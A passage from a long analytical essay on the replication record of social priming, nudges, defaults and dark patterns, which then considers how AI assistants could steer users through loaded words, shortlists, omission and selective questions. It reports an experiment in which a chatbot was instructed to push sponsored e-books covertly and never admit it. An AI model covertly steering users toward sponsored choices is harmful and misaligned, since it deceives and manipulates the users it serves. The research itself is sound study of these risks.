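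The first sign of trouble came two years later, when Dijksterhuis and colleagues included the same comparison in two experiments and found effects of 0.25 and 0.29, neither statistically significant. Their paper focused instead on students who also had to think about a particular old person, Princess Juliana, the Dutch Queen Mother, and who then walked *faster*. The researchers attributed the weakness of the ordinary effect to a judgement task that came between the words and the walk. Schimmack argues that several later papers also reported a new condition that changed the effect without reproducing the effect itself. One outside researcher, N. Wyer, did find a large slowing (d = 0.70) in 2011.

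Schimmack pooled 15 tests of old-age words from the literature up to 2012 and corrected for publication bias. The average effect size was 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. If 0.42 were the true effect, an experiment with 30 students would have about a 20% chance of a significant result, and two such experiments would both succeed about 4% of the time. Either Bargh's team was lucky, or something about its set-up inflated the result.

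Doyen and colleagues changed opinion with a test in Brussels. They doubted the stopwatch timing that Bargh's team had used, so they hid infrared sensors in a corridor and timed 120 students walking down it. Those who had read old-age words took 6.27 seconds on average and the others took 6.39, a difference in the opposite direction to Bargh's and well within chance. With 60 people per group, the experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as Bargh's, but it had only about a 30% chance of detecting one as small as Dijksterhuis's.

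Doyen and colleagues then tested whether the experimenters' expectations could have produced the original result. They recruited ten students to run the sessions. In an hour-long briefing, they told half the students that the old-age words would slow people down and the other half that the words would speed people up. The first participant each experimenter met was an accomplice who behaved as the briefing had predicted. The experimenters then tested 50 real participants, knowing which words each had read, and timed their walks by stopwatch while the sensors recorded them.

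| What the experimenter expected | Timed by | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |

When experimenters expected slower walking, students who had read old-age words took 0.43 seconds longer, as measured by the sensors. When experimenters expected faster walking, the speed-up appeared only on the stopwatches, so the experimenters had mistimed the students. The experimenters' expectations had a larger effect than the words. Averaged over both sets of words, sensor times were about 0.7 seconds longer with experimenters who expected slow walking than with those who expected fast walking. The students presumably picked up something in the experimenter's pace or manner.

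Doyen and colleagues concluded that the words can slow people's walking, but only when other cues in the situation also encourage it. The evidence for this is thin, since the experiment had 50 people, or about 12 in each of four groups, which is fewer per group than Bargh had. The experiment shows fairly well that a hand-held stopwatch is unreliable when the person using it expects a particular result. It also complicates the claim that people were unaware of the effect, because the students who slowed down tended to report walking more slowly than usual, although almost none connected this with the sentences.

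Bargh replied in a blog post that he later took down. According to Schimmack, he said that the experimenter in the 1996 study had not known which words each student had read. If so, the experimenter's expectations are a weaker explanation for the original result, but this does not explain why the effect was missing in Brussels when nobody expected anything. Bargh also suggested that Belgians might not associate old age with slowness. He objected that Doyen and colleagues had put an old-age word in all 30 sentences, so students might have noticed the theme, which would cancel the effect. The Brussels group ran another replication to address his objections, and it also failed.

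Daniel Kahneman, whose bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* had promoted priming, urged Bargh and other leading researchers to settle the matter by replicating one another's work. They did not do so, and other researchers ran the tests instead.

### Professors, hostile sentences and money

The most informative of these tests were registered replication reports, in which many laboratories follow one protocol fixed in advance. In both reports discussed here, one of the original researchers vetted the protocol.

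O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report*, retested a 1998 finding by Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg that people who imagined being a professor answered 13% more trivia questions correctly than people who imagined being a football hooligan. Participants spent five minutes writing about their life in that role, then answered 30 questions for what they believed was a separate project. Dijksterhuis and two colleagues had rerun the study beforehand to check the procedure and found an overall difference of 2% to 3%, all of it among men. The replication, with 4,493 people in 23 laboratories, found a difference of 0.14%, and men were no more affected than women.

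A second *Registered Replication Report*, by McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2017), repeated one of the founding studies. In 1979, Srull and Wyer had people unscramble sentences such as "break his nose" and then read about a man called Donald, who did mildly disagreeable things like insisting that a waitress replace all the dirty silverware. People who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated Donald about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. Their study had 96 participants in 24 conditions, four in each, and Wyer later said the published statistics might contain an error.

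The replication's main analysis included 5,610 people from 22 laboratories. Those who unscrambled 24 hostile sentences out of 30 rated the man 0.08 points more hostile (d = 0.06) than those who unscrambled 6 out of 30. The confidence interval just excluded zero, so this might be a real effect, but a second measure, which asked people to judge a list of ambiguous actions, moved by 0.08 points in the opposite direction. McCarthy and colleagues calculate that a researcher would need 4,362 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.06.

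The participants had worked through a thick booklet in lecture halls, in groups of at least 50. Wyer had said before the data came in that these conditions might affect the results. The social psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues have made the point a general defence, arguing that many multi-laboratory replications fail because bored participants barely engage with the material. The worry is reasonable, since words are not expected to prime students who have not read them.

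McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues tried to remove that excuse in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* (2021). In 29 laboratories, people worked through the task in quiet rooms. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or suspected that the sentences had influenced them. They also checked that the data could reveal effects that certainly exist, such as men reporting that they were about 8 centimetres taller than women. Each laboratory ran both the original procedure and a version with sentences and a story it had written and tested for its own students. The effect was 0.09 in the first and 0.06 in the second, neither significantly different from zero.

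This does not fully answer Baumeister's argument, because someone can pass an attention check without caring about the task. Exclusions in the original procedure were also uneven, at 38% of people in the hostile condition and 30% in the neutral one, so the remaining groups were not strictly comparable. Still, both the hostile sentences and the five minutes of writing about being a professor had every reasonable chance to work.

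These results also show that statistical checks on published work can mislead. A *p-curve* analysis uses only the significant results in a literature and tests whether very small p values outnumber those just below the threshold, as they should if the effect is real. In 2016, the blog post *hostile priming effects seem to be robust* applied a p-curve to 18 published hostility effects and found clear signs of a real effect. Another analyst reached a similar conclusion about professor priming in 2017. The multi-laboratory studies then found almost no effect in either case.

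Money priming followed the same course. In 2006, Vohs, Mead and Goode reported that reminders of money made people donate less, work longer before asking for help and place two chairs further apart, with effect sizes between 0.64 and 0.86. Lodder and colleagues later pooled 246 money-priming effects in a meta-analysis. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the overall average was 0.31, but the average for preregistered studies was 0.01. Pashler and colleagues also found almost no effect when they tried to replicate a claim that plotting two distant points on graph paper makes people feel less close to their families. Students who plotted near points rated that closeness at 5.39 out of 7, and students who plotted distant points rated it at 5.36.

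### Seventy close replications

Mac Giolla and colleagues searched for every close replication of a social priming study and found 70, covering 49 original findings. The replications had a median of 126 participants, compared with 57 in the originals. The effect was smaller than the original in 94% of the replications and statistically significant in the original direction in only 17%.

Of the 70 replications, 12 (17%) succeeded. All 12 were among the 18 that had at least one author from the original paper, so the 52 replications by independent teams produced no successes.

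Zero successes out of 52 is what one would expect if the effects did not exist. A study of a nonexistent effect yields a significant result in a given direction 2.5% of the time by chance, so 52 such studies would produce one or two false successes on average, and none about a quarter of the time. If the true effect were 0.2, a study of 126 people would detect it about 20% of the time, and the chance of 52 failures in a row would be 0.8⁵², or roughly 1 in 100,000. The mean effect was also near zero in independent replications (0.002, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.03), while it was 0.40 in replications with an original author.

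Flexible analysis and experimenters' expectations fit the results better than a special skill among original authors or overlooked details of the setting. Only one of the 12 successful replications was preregistered, which left the other teams free to choose among analyses, and the walking study shows how an experimenter's hopes can affect both participants and stopwatch timings. Any skill that only original authors had would have to be very rare, Mac Giolla and colleagues argue, because more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications. If the effects instead depended on details of the setting, all 52 independent attempts must have gotten wrong a detail that mattered enough to wipe out the effect, and none of the theorists had specified those details in advance.

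The count has limits. The 52 independent attempts cover 35 findings, which sceptics may have chosen because they looked fragile. Mac Giolla and colleagues included only studies that explicitly set out to repeat a named experiment, so the count may omit successes like Wyer's in 2011. They also left out experiments that compare each person with themselves across many trials, mostly because published reports of these experiments omit the figures needed to calculate d.

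### What a positive average can show

Defenders of priming rely mainly on meta-analyses. In 2016, Weingarten and colleagues pooled 352 effects from studies that presented words closely tied to an action or goal and then measured behaviour. They found an average effect size of 0.35. Dai and colleagues later analysed a broader set of 351 studies, with more than 850 effects, and found an average of 0.37. They also found a positive average in unpublished reports (0.26), which is evidence against the view that journals created the whole effect by rejecting failures. They concluded that priming is real and robust.

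They also found signs of publication bias and tried several corrections, with very different results.

| How Dai and colleagues estimated the effect | d |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.37 |
| Projecting from small studies to a perfectly precise one, first method | 0.15 |
| The same, second method | 0.29 |
| Assuming that journals strongly favour significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| Assuming that journals strongly favour significant results in the predicted direction only | 0.03 |
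| Preregistered studies only (13 effects) | 0.02 |

Dai and colleagues prefer the assumption behind the 0.27, because their collection contains negative effects as well as positive ones. Negative effects can be published, as was the finding that students walked faster after thinking about Princess Juliana, but that finding came with a theory that explained it. A researcher who predicted slowing and found the reverse, with no theory to explain it, would have had a harder time getting published, so the truth probably lies between the two assumptions. A further method, which assumed that journals were 10,000 times more likely to publish significant results, still gave an average effect of 0.14.

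Dai and colleagues say that 13 effects from preregistered studies are too few to be conclusive, and that people who run replications can also make choices that favour the result they expect. Those 13 effects, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.24, are weak evidence on their own. They look stronger alongside the 52 independent replications and the multi-laboratory studies, which support the same conclusion.

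Schimmack criticized the meta-analysis in Replication Index's *Priming*, also in August 2026. He mainly objects that pooling selected results cannot undo the selection. He also objects that Dai and colleagues report a confidence interval for the average but no *prediction interval*, the range in which the true effect of a new study would probably fall. Based on a rough calculation from their published variances, true effects in their collection appear to vary around 0.37 with a standard deviation of about 0.4, which gives a 95% range from about −0.4 to 1.15. On those figures, roughly one priming procedure in six would have no effect or backfire.

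A third objection is that much of this influence may not have been hidden. About 84% of the effects in the collection come from visible primes, and only 38% come from studies that questioned participants step by step about what they had noticed. In one visual prime that Dai and colleagues describe, participants watch an experimenter being rude to somebody. That could well change how people behave, but we don't need a theory of the unconscious to explain it.

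Schimmack is right that the average does not show that priming is robust, but it would go too far to say that it shows nothing. Among 351 such varied studies, some of the effects are probably real, perhaps because the cue reminded people of a norm or revealed what the experimenter wanted. But a mixture of real effects and selected flukes can produce the same average. The original studies in Mac Giolla and colleagues' count had an average effect of 0.72. If half of a literature consisted of flukes of that average size and the other half averaged zero, the overall average would be 0.36. This does not prove that the observed average of 0.37 arose that way, but the average alone cannot rule it out.

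An earlier meta-analysis had estimated the effect of priming on people's impressions of others, including how hostile they seem, at 0.35, almost the same figure. When 29 laboratories measured the hostility effect directly, they got only 0.09 and 0.06.

### Loaded words in a chatbot's replies

A company that wants its assistant's users to spend more could have the assistant scatter words such as "luxury", "treat" and "deserve" through answers about other things. Smolinski and colleagues feared something similar from negotiating agents.

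For the scheme to work, the words would first have to make the idea of indulgence stand out from everything else in the reply. In the laboratory, up to 30 of 30 sentences carried the theme, whereas a 300-word answer about tax returns might contain five loaded words. The activation would then have to last until the user bought something, but semantic priming experiments present the second word shortly after the first, and participants in the hostility replications gave their ratings immediately. The idea of luxury would also have to lead to spending rather than, say, to thoughts of an unpaid credit card. Theorists themselves expect primes to reverse under some conditions, as the Princess Juliana result illustrates. On Bargh's own account, the user must also not notice the theme.

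The first requirement is partly plausible because semantic priming is real, but independent laboratories have failed to reproduce the finding that activating an idea changes behaviour.

None of these replications used a chatbot, so they are indirect evidence. The two chatbot experiments described earlier tested hidden aims, not incidental words. A direct test of priming would give two groups chatbot replies that differ only in irrelevant words, then measure a real choice. If the effect were as small as the 0.06 found in the lecture halls, the test would need nearly 9,000 people.

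A chatbot can produce endless text and talk to the same person every day, but repetition would strengthen a weak effect only if the effect exists and each dose adds to the last. The evidence suggests that larger doses add little. In the 2017 hostility study, which in effect compared doses, four times as many hostile sentences moved the rating by less than a tenth of a point. Dai and colleagues found no significant relationship between the proportion of primes in a task and the size of the effect. Bargh's defence of the walking study implies that extra words weaken the effect, because people notice them. A system with millions of users could measure a tiny effect more precisely than any laboratory, but that would not make the effect larger.

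A narrower version of the claim remains the most open. In 2016, Payne, Brown-Iannuzzi and Loersch reported that words such as "gamble" made people more likely to bet in a simulated card game. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that designs of this general kind, which test the same person repeatedly with little delay between prime and response, are more promising than the classic ones. Mac Giolla and colleagues had to leave such designs out. The nearest equivalent in a product would be a betting app whose assistant uses such a word just before each wager. That is much narrower than steering someone's purchases or politics through incidental words.

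Loaded words can still affect a decision when they describe the choice itself. If an assistant calls an investment "a gamble", the user learns, or thinks they learn, something about the investment. That effect comes from the word's meaning, so it does not depend on whether social priming exists.

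## Defaults, ordering and other arrangements of choice

An assistant could move an investment down a list, put a tick beside a rival product, or make the alternatives harder to find, instead of calling the investment "a gamble". Such arrangements make up the choice architecture of a decision. A nudge is a change to them that a designer hopes will alter behaviour without removing options or greatly changing incentives. People can usually see the whole arrangement, but they may not realise that it affected them or that somebody chose it for that purpose.

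### Does a nudge need to go unnoticed?

A default takes effect when a person does nothing. Some people never notice a pre-ticked box, while others notice it and leave it because they take it as a recommendation, feel that changing it means giving something up, or don't want to make the effort. Anyone who takes the default as a recommendation must have seen it, so hiding it could weaken its effect.

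Order and prominence affect which options a person considers. Someone who reads a list from the top and stops at the first acceptable entry will tend to choose early entries. They may know that they read lists this way, but they are less likely to know why a particular entry came first.

Friction is effort that a designer adds to one option or removes from another. Researchers call obstructive friction "sludge". A customer who has to phone a company to cancel a subscription notices the call. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) cites a meta-analysis of healthy-eating studies in which putting healthy food within easier reach had larger effects than nutrition labels or attractive graphics.

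Reminders and social-norm messages cannot work unless people notice them. A reminder brings back an intention the person already had. A social-norm message tells people what others do. In one trial, more than 600,000 American households received regular letters comparing their energy use with that of similar neighbours, and they cut their consumption by 2% on average.

*Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) cites research that counts against the textbook explanation that nudges act on fast, automatic thinking and bypass deliberation. In that research, people were no more susceptible when deciding automatically than when deliberating, and telling them about the nudge made no difference. Whether they already wanted the option did matter. A nudge can therefore influence people who don't notice its effect or know its aim, without depending on their ignorance.

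### The dispute over the average

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants and first reported an average effect of d = 0.45. According to erikgahner.dk's *How effective is nudging? #3*, they then revised about 50 effect sizes and removed a few from a retracted study, which lowered the average to 0.43 over 447 effects. In the first version, they expected about 15% of nudges to backfire. They also found signs of publication bias and calculated that severe bias would bring the average close to zero, but they thought the data only partly supported assuming bias that severe.

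Others thought it well supported. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that combines many models of how publication bias might work and gives more weight to those that predict the data better. Their corrected average was 0.04, or 0.11 when they kept only the most precise estimate from each study. The results differed by type of nudge:

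| Type of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected d | Corrected d, most precise estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing options (labels, social comparisons) | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Arranging options (defaults, effort, range of options) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Helping people follow through (reminders, commitments) | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The evidence went against an average effect of describing options or helping people follow through. It was inconclusive about arranging options, for which the plausible range of the first corrected estimate ran from 0 to 0.43. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got estimates of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They named defaults as one of the few exceptions to the claim in their title.

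Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, the psychologists who write the blog Data Colada, thought both sides were arguing about a meaningless number. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), they looked up the largest and smallest effects among the reminders and the food nudges. The largest reminder effect came from a study that texted teenagers about bedtime. The texts had no overall effect on the 46 teenagers' sleep but seemed to help the 20 who were white, and only that result (d = 1.18) entered the meta-analysis. The largest food effect (d = 3.08) came from a cafeteria where people ate more pasta on days when it secretly served bigger portions. Barbara Rolls, who ran that study, told the bloggers that it involved no nudging. The smallest food effect was negative because people chose fewer vegetarian dishes when a menu put them in a separate section, as the researchers had expected.

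Simmons and colleagues also found the corrected averages implausible. Maier's group had estimated that financial nudges have an average effect of zero with no variation, which would mean that neither a default for car insurance nor a reminder of a promise to repay a loan has any effect.

In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues conceded that some nudges may work and said that, with hindsight, they would have put "No Overall Evidence" in the title. But they defended averaging as protection against flukes. Extreme results from small studies should be corrected towards the group average, just as extreme scores on an unreliable awareness test should be. For the bedtime texts, this correction reduced the estimate from 1.18 to 0.07, because a sample of 20 teenagers provides little information and other reminders had almost no effect.

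This answer works well for the bedtime texts but less well for the portion sizes, where the large effect was not due to chance and the only question is whether it belongs in the data. The average is mainly useful to someone who has to guess how an unfamiliar nudge will perform. A company designing a checkout page chooses its nudges deliberately and can discard the ones that fail.

### How a mean near zero can hide real effects

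Schimmack returned to the dispute in September 2026, in Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*. His main complaint is that the critics publicised an average near zero without giving equal prominence to the variation around it. Their model implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between the true effects of different nudges. If those effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.04, 100 nudges would divide up roughly as follows:

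| True effect (d) | If nudges do nothing | If effects average 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 or lower | 0 | 21 |
| Between −0.2 and 0.2 | 100 | 49 |
| 0.2 or higher | 0 | 30 |

For choices that half of people would make anyway, using all 100 nudges would raise uptake by about 1.5 percentage points on average. An official who saw only that average might reasonably give up on nudging, but one who could tell in advance which 30 nudges belonged in the bottom row would not.

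Schimmack also calculates that the positive effects alone average 0.26 under this model and 0.44 under another that critics used. The 0.26 mostly reflects the spread of effects, since the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 averages 0.24. It does not show that researchers can predict which nudges will work. The spread may also be too large, because the pasta study contributed to it and, as Szaszi and colleagues point out, publication bias can create variation as well as inflate averages.

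His better argument is that publication bias may not explain why so few results are negative. About 91% of the published estimates are positive. The correction models assume that true effects are symmetrical around their mean, which implies that many negative results went unpublished. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. In that case, the average effect would be well above zero.

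Schimmack also used a method that makes no assumption about negative effects. It predicted that 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again if someone repeated the studies exactly. This is only a forecast. A similar statistical check once favoured hostile priming, but the effect almost vanished when dozens of laboratories tested it. Trials whose results all became available, whatever they showed, are better evidence.

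### What happened outside the journals

Two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to government services, kept a record of every trial they ran. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals. The nudges were mostly letters, emails and postcards that simplified a message, reminded people of a deadline or told them what others did.

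In the journal studies, the average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points, from a base of 26%. In the government trials, the average increase was 1.4 points, from a base of 17%. These increases correspond to a d of about 0.25 and 0.05 on the bell curve used earlier for book buyers.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to publication bias. They estimate that journal trials without a significant result were one-tenth as likely to be written up and published, and that without this selection the journal average would have been 3.9 points. Small samples made the selection worse. The typical academic nudge reached 484 people, compared with about 10,000 for the typical government nudge, and the typical academic trial could reliably detect only an effect of 6.3 points or more. Most of the remaining gap came from differences in the nudges themselves,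 since academics more often dealt with people face to face or changed the design of the choice.

Some of the journal results were wrong. The three largest effects came from a Swedish supermarket where a researcher dressed as an employee stopped customers on their way to the bananas. The study reported that telling them organic bananas cost no more than others raised the organic share from 25% to 76%, but it used the previous week's sales as the comparison. After the Data Colada team pointed out this and other errors in *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos dropped the faulty studies and lowered the journal average to 6.4 points, still more than four times the government figure.

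The 1.4-point average effect in the government trials is real, costs almost nothing to obtain, and is more than independent replications have found for social priming. But DellaVigna and Linos excluded the one trial that changed a default because it differed so much from the rest, so their average describes letters and reminders better than it describes checkout pages.

The results are weaker for climate behaviour. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies that tried to get people to save energy or water, recycle, drive less and so on without paying them. The average effect was 0.093 in the desired direction before correction and zero after it, with a 98% probability under their model that the true average is exactly zero. The average effect of social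 comparisons fell from 0.077 to 0.008.

A mean of zero counts more heavily against these interventions than against nudges in general, because the effects here vary much less. Hardaker and colleagues estimate the standard deviation at 0.04, with a plausible upper limit of 0.11. Even at that limit, only about 3 interventions in 100 would have an effect of 0.2 or more.

Two of their results leave some room for doubt. Their analysis gave nearly all the weight to one type of correction, which treats the tendency of small studies to report larger effects as a sign of bias. When they left it out, the average was 0.064 and the evidence no longer favoured either side. The 11 estimates classed specifically as nudges still averaged 0.169 after correction, although the range included zero.

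Broader summaries show the same sensitivity. Conti and colleagues describe a synthesis of 14 nudge meta-analyses with an average effect of 0.27 before correction, 0.29 after one correction and 0.004 after another. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covered 269 meta-analyses, including some of financial incentives, and found a corrected average of 0.063. A small positive effect seems the best guess for nudges that can be delivered in a letter.

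### Defaults

Defaults have a much stronger record. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 comparisons between opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice, covering 73,675 people. The average effect was d = 0.68. For yes-or-no choices, the opt-out version raised acceptance by about 27 percentage points. They found no sign that failed studies had gone unpublished, and one test suggested that some large effects were missing, although such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. Both figures compare opposite defaults, and a form with no default would probably fall between the two, so the figures overstate what a company gains by adding a default to a neutral form.

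The best-known example of a default effect is organ donation. In European countries that presume consent, registration is nearly 60 percentage points higher than in countries that ask people to sign up. But presumed consent registers everyone who does nothing, including people who have never thought about the question, so the gap shows how many people leave the default alone but is little evidence of how many would agree if asked.

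Default effects also vary widely around the average. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, 10 showed no significant effect and 2 showed a significant effect in reverse. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, contrasts earlier researchers' description of default effects as "powerful and law-like" with the many null and negative results. In one experiment, economists registering for a conference could pay to offset the carbon from their travel, and 39% paid when they had to opt in, compared with 44% when they had to opt out. The difference may have been small because economists are unusually alert to fees, or because most of them already had a view about carbon offsets.

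Jachimowicz and colleagues tested several explanations for the variation. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller effects on environmental ones. They also worked better when people could read them as advice from whoever designed the form (*endorsement*) or as something they already had and would have to give up (*endowment*). These factors left much of the variation unexplained. Endorsement matters most for worries about manipulation because it depends on trust. A person may follow a default because they mistake it for honest advice, unaware that the designer chose it for profit.

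Long-run evidence comes from American workplace pensions. Early studies found that far more employees saved for retirement when their employer enrolled them automatically, and governments built policy on that result. The gap narrows with time. Among workers hired before one such scheme began, participation rose from about 25% to about 80% within 20 months, according to a graph in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*.

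In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), several of whom had done the early research, measured pension savings as well as enrolment. They studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, and compared about 62,000 people hired in the year after the change with 56,000 hired in the year before. For each employee, they calculated the pension wealth left after that person quit and withdrew cash, then converted it into the steady savings rate that would have produced the same amount.

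Estimated in the manner of the early studies, the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income on average across the nine firms. The full calculation gave 0.6%, which is 77% less. Automatic enrolment alone added 0.6% and automatic increases alone added 0.2%. Choi and colleagues give four reasons for the difference:

- Employees whom nobody enrolled raised their own contributions over time and caught up.
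- Many people refused the automatic increases. Across 21 pension plans, 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third.
- Many left the firm before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions.
- On leaving, employees withdrew 42% of the balances in cash.

Nine firms is a small sample, and the investment company Vanguard reports that about 63% of employees in its plans accept automatic increases. Using that figure, Choi and colleagues raised their estimate for these increases from 0.2% to 0.9% of income, still well below what early researchers expected.

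The savings default worked initially, but people undid much of its effect over the following years, sometimes deliberately and sometimes by changing jobs. That is a problem for a government that wants people to be richer at 65, but not for a seller who wants somebody to book a particular hotel tonight and needs the default to work only once.

### Search rankings and dark patterns

Of all ordering effects, the ranking of search results has caused the most alarm. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants researched an election on a mock search engine, which put pages favouring one candidate at the top. Epstein and Robertson concluded that a biased ranking could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and that a search engine could disguise the bias so that people showed no awareness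 of it. The percentage is the growth in the favoured candidate's support, so a rise from 50 supporters to 60 in a group of 100 would count as 20%. Epstein's group found the effect again in 2017.

Those experiments changed the order of the results, which also changed what people read, since few people go far down a list. Tim Draws and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in a preregistered experiment in 2021. They gave people with mild opinions on a debated topic a short set of results that was balanced overall, and varied only the order. Attitudes changed no more when the order was biased than when it was not. In an exploratory analysis, people did move towards whichever view predominated among the pages they examined. This was not a close replication, and reordering a short, balanced list is a weaker manipulation than reordering a long one whose second half nobody reaches. But it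 suggests that position alone has little effect on opinions. A ranking seems to persuade by changing which arguments people encounter, and they read those arguments with full awareness.

"Dark patterns" are interface designs, such as a bright "accept" button beside a faint grey "other options", that push people into choices they might not otherwise make. They use the same devices as nudges, usually several at once and for the company's benefit. In an experiment published in 2021, the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered a large sample of Americans a dubious identity-protection service. People who saw a mildly manipulative version were more than twice as likely to sign up as people who saw a neutral one. Those who saw an aggressive version, which made them click through repeated screens to refuse, were almost four times as likely.

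Unlike the mild version, the aggressive one also made people angry. People stuck in a series of screens know what is happening and can resent it, though they sometimes still give in. For a company that wants to keep its customers, the mild version is probably the better choice. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were particularly effective. The first two rely on people misunderstanding what they are agreeing to, while obstruction works on people who understand but are tired of clicking.

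### When an assistant draws up the list

On an ordinary website, the designer sets the default and the order, but the shopper can usually scroll through the other options. Somebody who asks an AI assistant for a hotel in Lisbon may get three suggestions out of several hundred, with one named first and an offer to book it. The assistant has chosen the range, the order and the default in a single reply. If the user asks for more options, the same assistant chooses those too. To check its selection, the user would have to search elsewhere, which is the work they had hoped to avoid.

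The reply also meets both conditions under which defaults work best. It reads as advice because the user asked for it, and a reservation that the assistant has already filled in may feel like something to give up. If preselecting a hotel had the average effect of a default, a hotel that 20% of people would choose when its rival was preselected would be chosen by about 44% when it was preselected itself. But that average comes from pension forms and consumer experiments, and a traveller with firm views about price or location may behave more like the economists deciding on carbon offsets.

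The e-book experiment described earlier tested one part of this directly on people, and placement alone did little to sell the sponsored titles. This finding, like the balanced search results, should reduce worry about order by itself. However, the shoppers could browse a catalogue, so the experiment is weaker evidence about an assistant whose shortlist is all the user sees.

Omission also fits awkwardly into the usual ideas about hidden influence. The user sees every word of the shortlist, so no stimulus is concealed, and they may know that the list shaped their choice. But however closely they read the reply, they cannot tell which hotels the assistant left out, or whether it left them out because they were bad or because they paid no commission.

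An assistant with permission to act goes further, because a user who does nothing accepts whatever it does. When an agent reorders groceries or renews insurance, every purchase has a default. The pension studies suggest that people will override some of these defaults when a reminder or a visible deduction prompts them, as most employees did when their contributions were due to rise. An agent that renews a policy without mentioning the price removes that prompt, but asking first and showing two cheaper quotes would restore it and take only a few seconds.

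## Steering a conversation by emphasis, omission and doubt

An assistant that shortlists three hotels in Lisbon also has to describe them. It might give the first a warm paragraph about the view, remark that some guests find the second hotel's street noisy, and offer only a name and a price for the third. Every word could be true, but the traveller would not know that the first hotel paid for its paragraph, that the list leaves out a cheaper hotel two streets away, or that the first hotel's street is just as noisy.

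A traveller in this position is unaware of the aim. It is harder to say whether they are also unaware of the influence. If someone asked why they rejected the second hotel, they would mention the noise. They would be right that the remark about noise put them off, but wrong to think that the first hotel is quieter.

Questions can steer a choice too. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a test in which an assistant questioned 40 simulated shoppers and an AI model then chose a product for each based on the answers. The sponsored product was the best choice for 16 of the 40, and the model chose it 40% of the time after neutral questions. When the assistant asked about whatever favoured the sponsored product, the model chose it 70% of the time, and 12 shoppers ended up worse off. The result may not carry over to real shoppers. But if an assistant asks someone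 only about battery life, it has made no false or one-sided statement for that person to object to.

Two well-studied effects make this sort of steering plausible. *Framing* means describing the same options in different terms. In the classic experiment, a disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble. More of them gamble when the outcomes are described as deaths than when the same outcomes are described as lives saved. Anchoring, discussed earlier with hidden numbers, also works with visible ones. For example, people who first see a height for Mount Everest that is far too low tend to give lower estimates of its actual height.

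Framing and anchoring have a good replication record. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and both effects were among the ten that replicated consistently. The two clear failures were both priming effects. A picture of the American flag was supposed to make people more conservative, and faint banknotes behind a questionnaire were supposed to make them more supportive of the existing social system. Participants did all the experiments in one session, so the same people responded to the frames but not to the banknotes. This counts against the explanation that priming studies fail because participants are bored.

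In the framing experiment, though, everyone received the same facts. A sponsored chatbot can also choose which facts to give, so the laboratory results cannot show how much a sponsor would gain.

### The e-book experiment

The most thorough test on people is the e-book experiment mentioned earlier. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro recruited 2,012 Americans who read e-books every week. Each browsed a catalogue of 5,495 titles and picked one to receive. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books suited readers no better than the others, and a shopper choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

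Some shoppers used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot that showed five books at a time. In the placement condition, the chatbot put the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's descriptions. In the persuasion condition, it had instructions to push the sponsored books hard and never admit doing so. Another group got the same persuasion, plus an advance warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. For the last group, the chatbot had instructions to persuade subtly enough that shoppers would not notice.

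| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Kept the book instead of $1, before and after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1%, then 31.8% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3%, then 27.0% |
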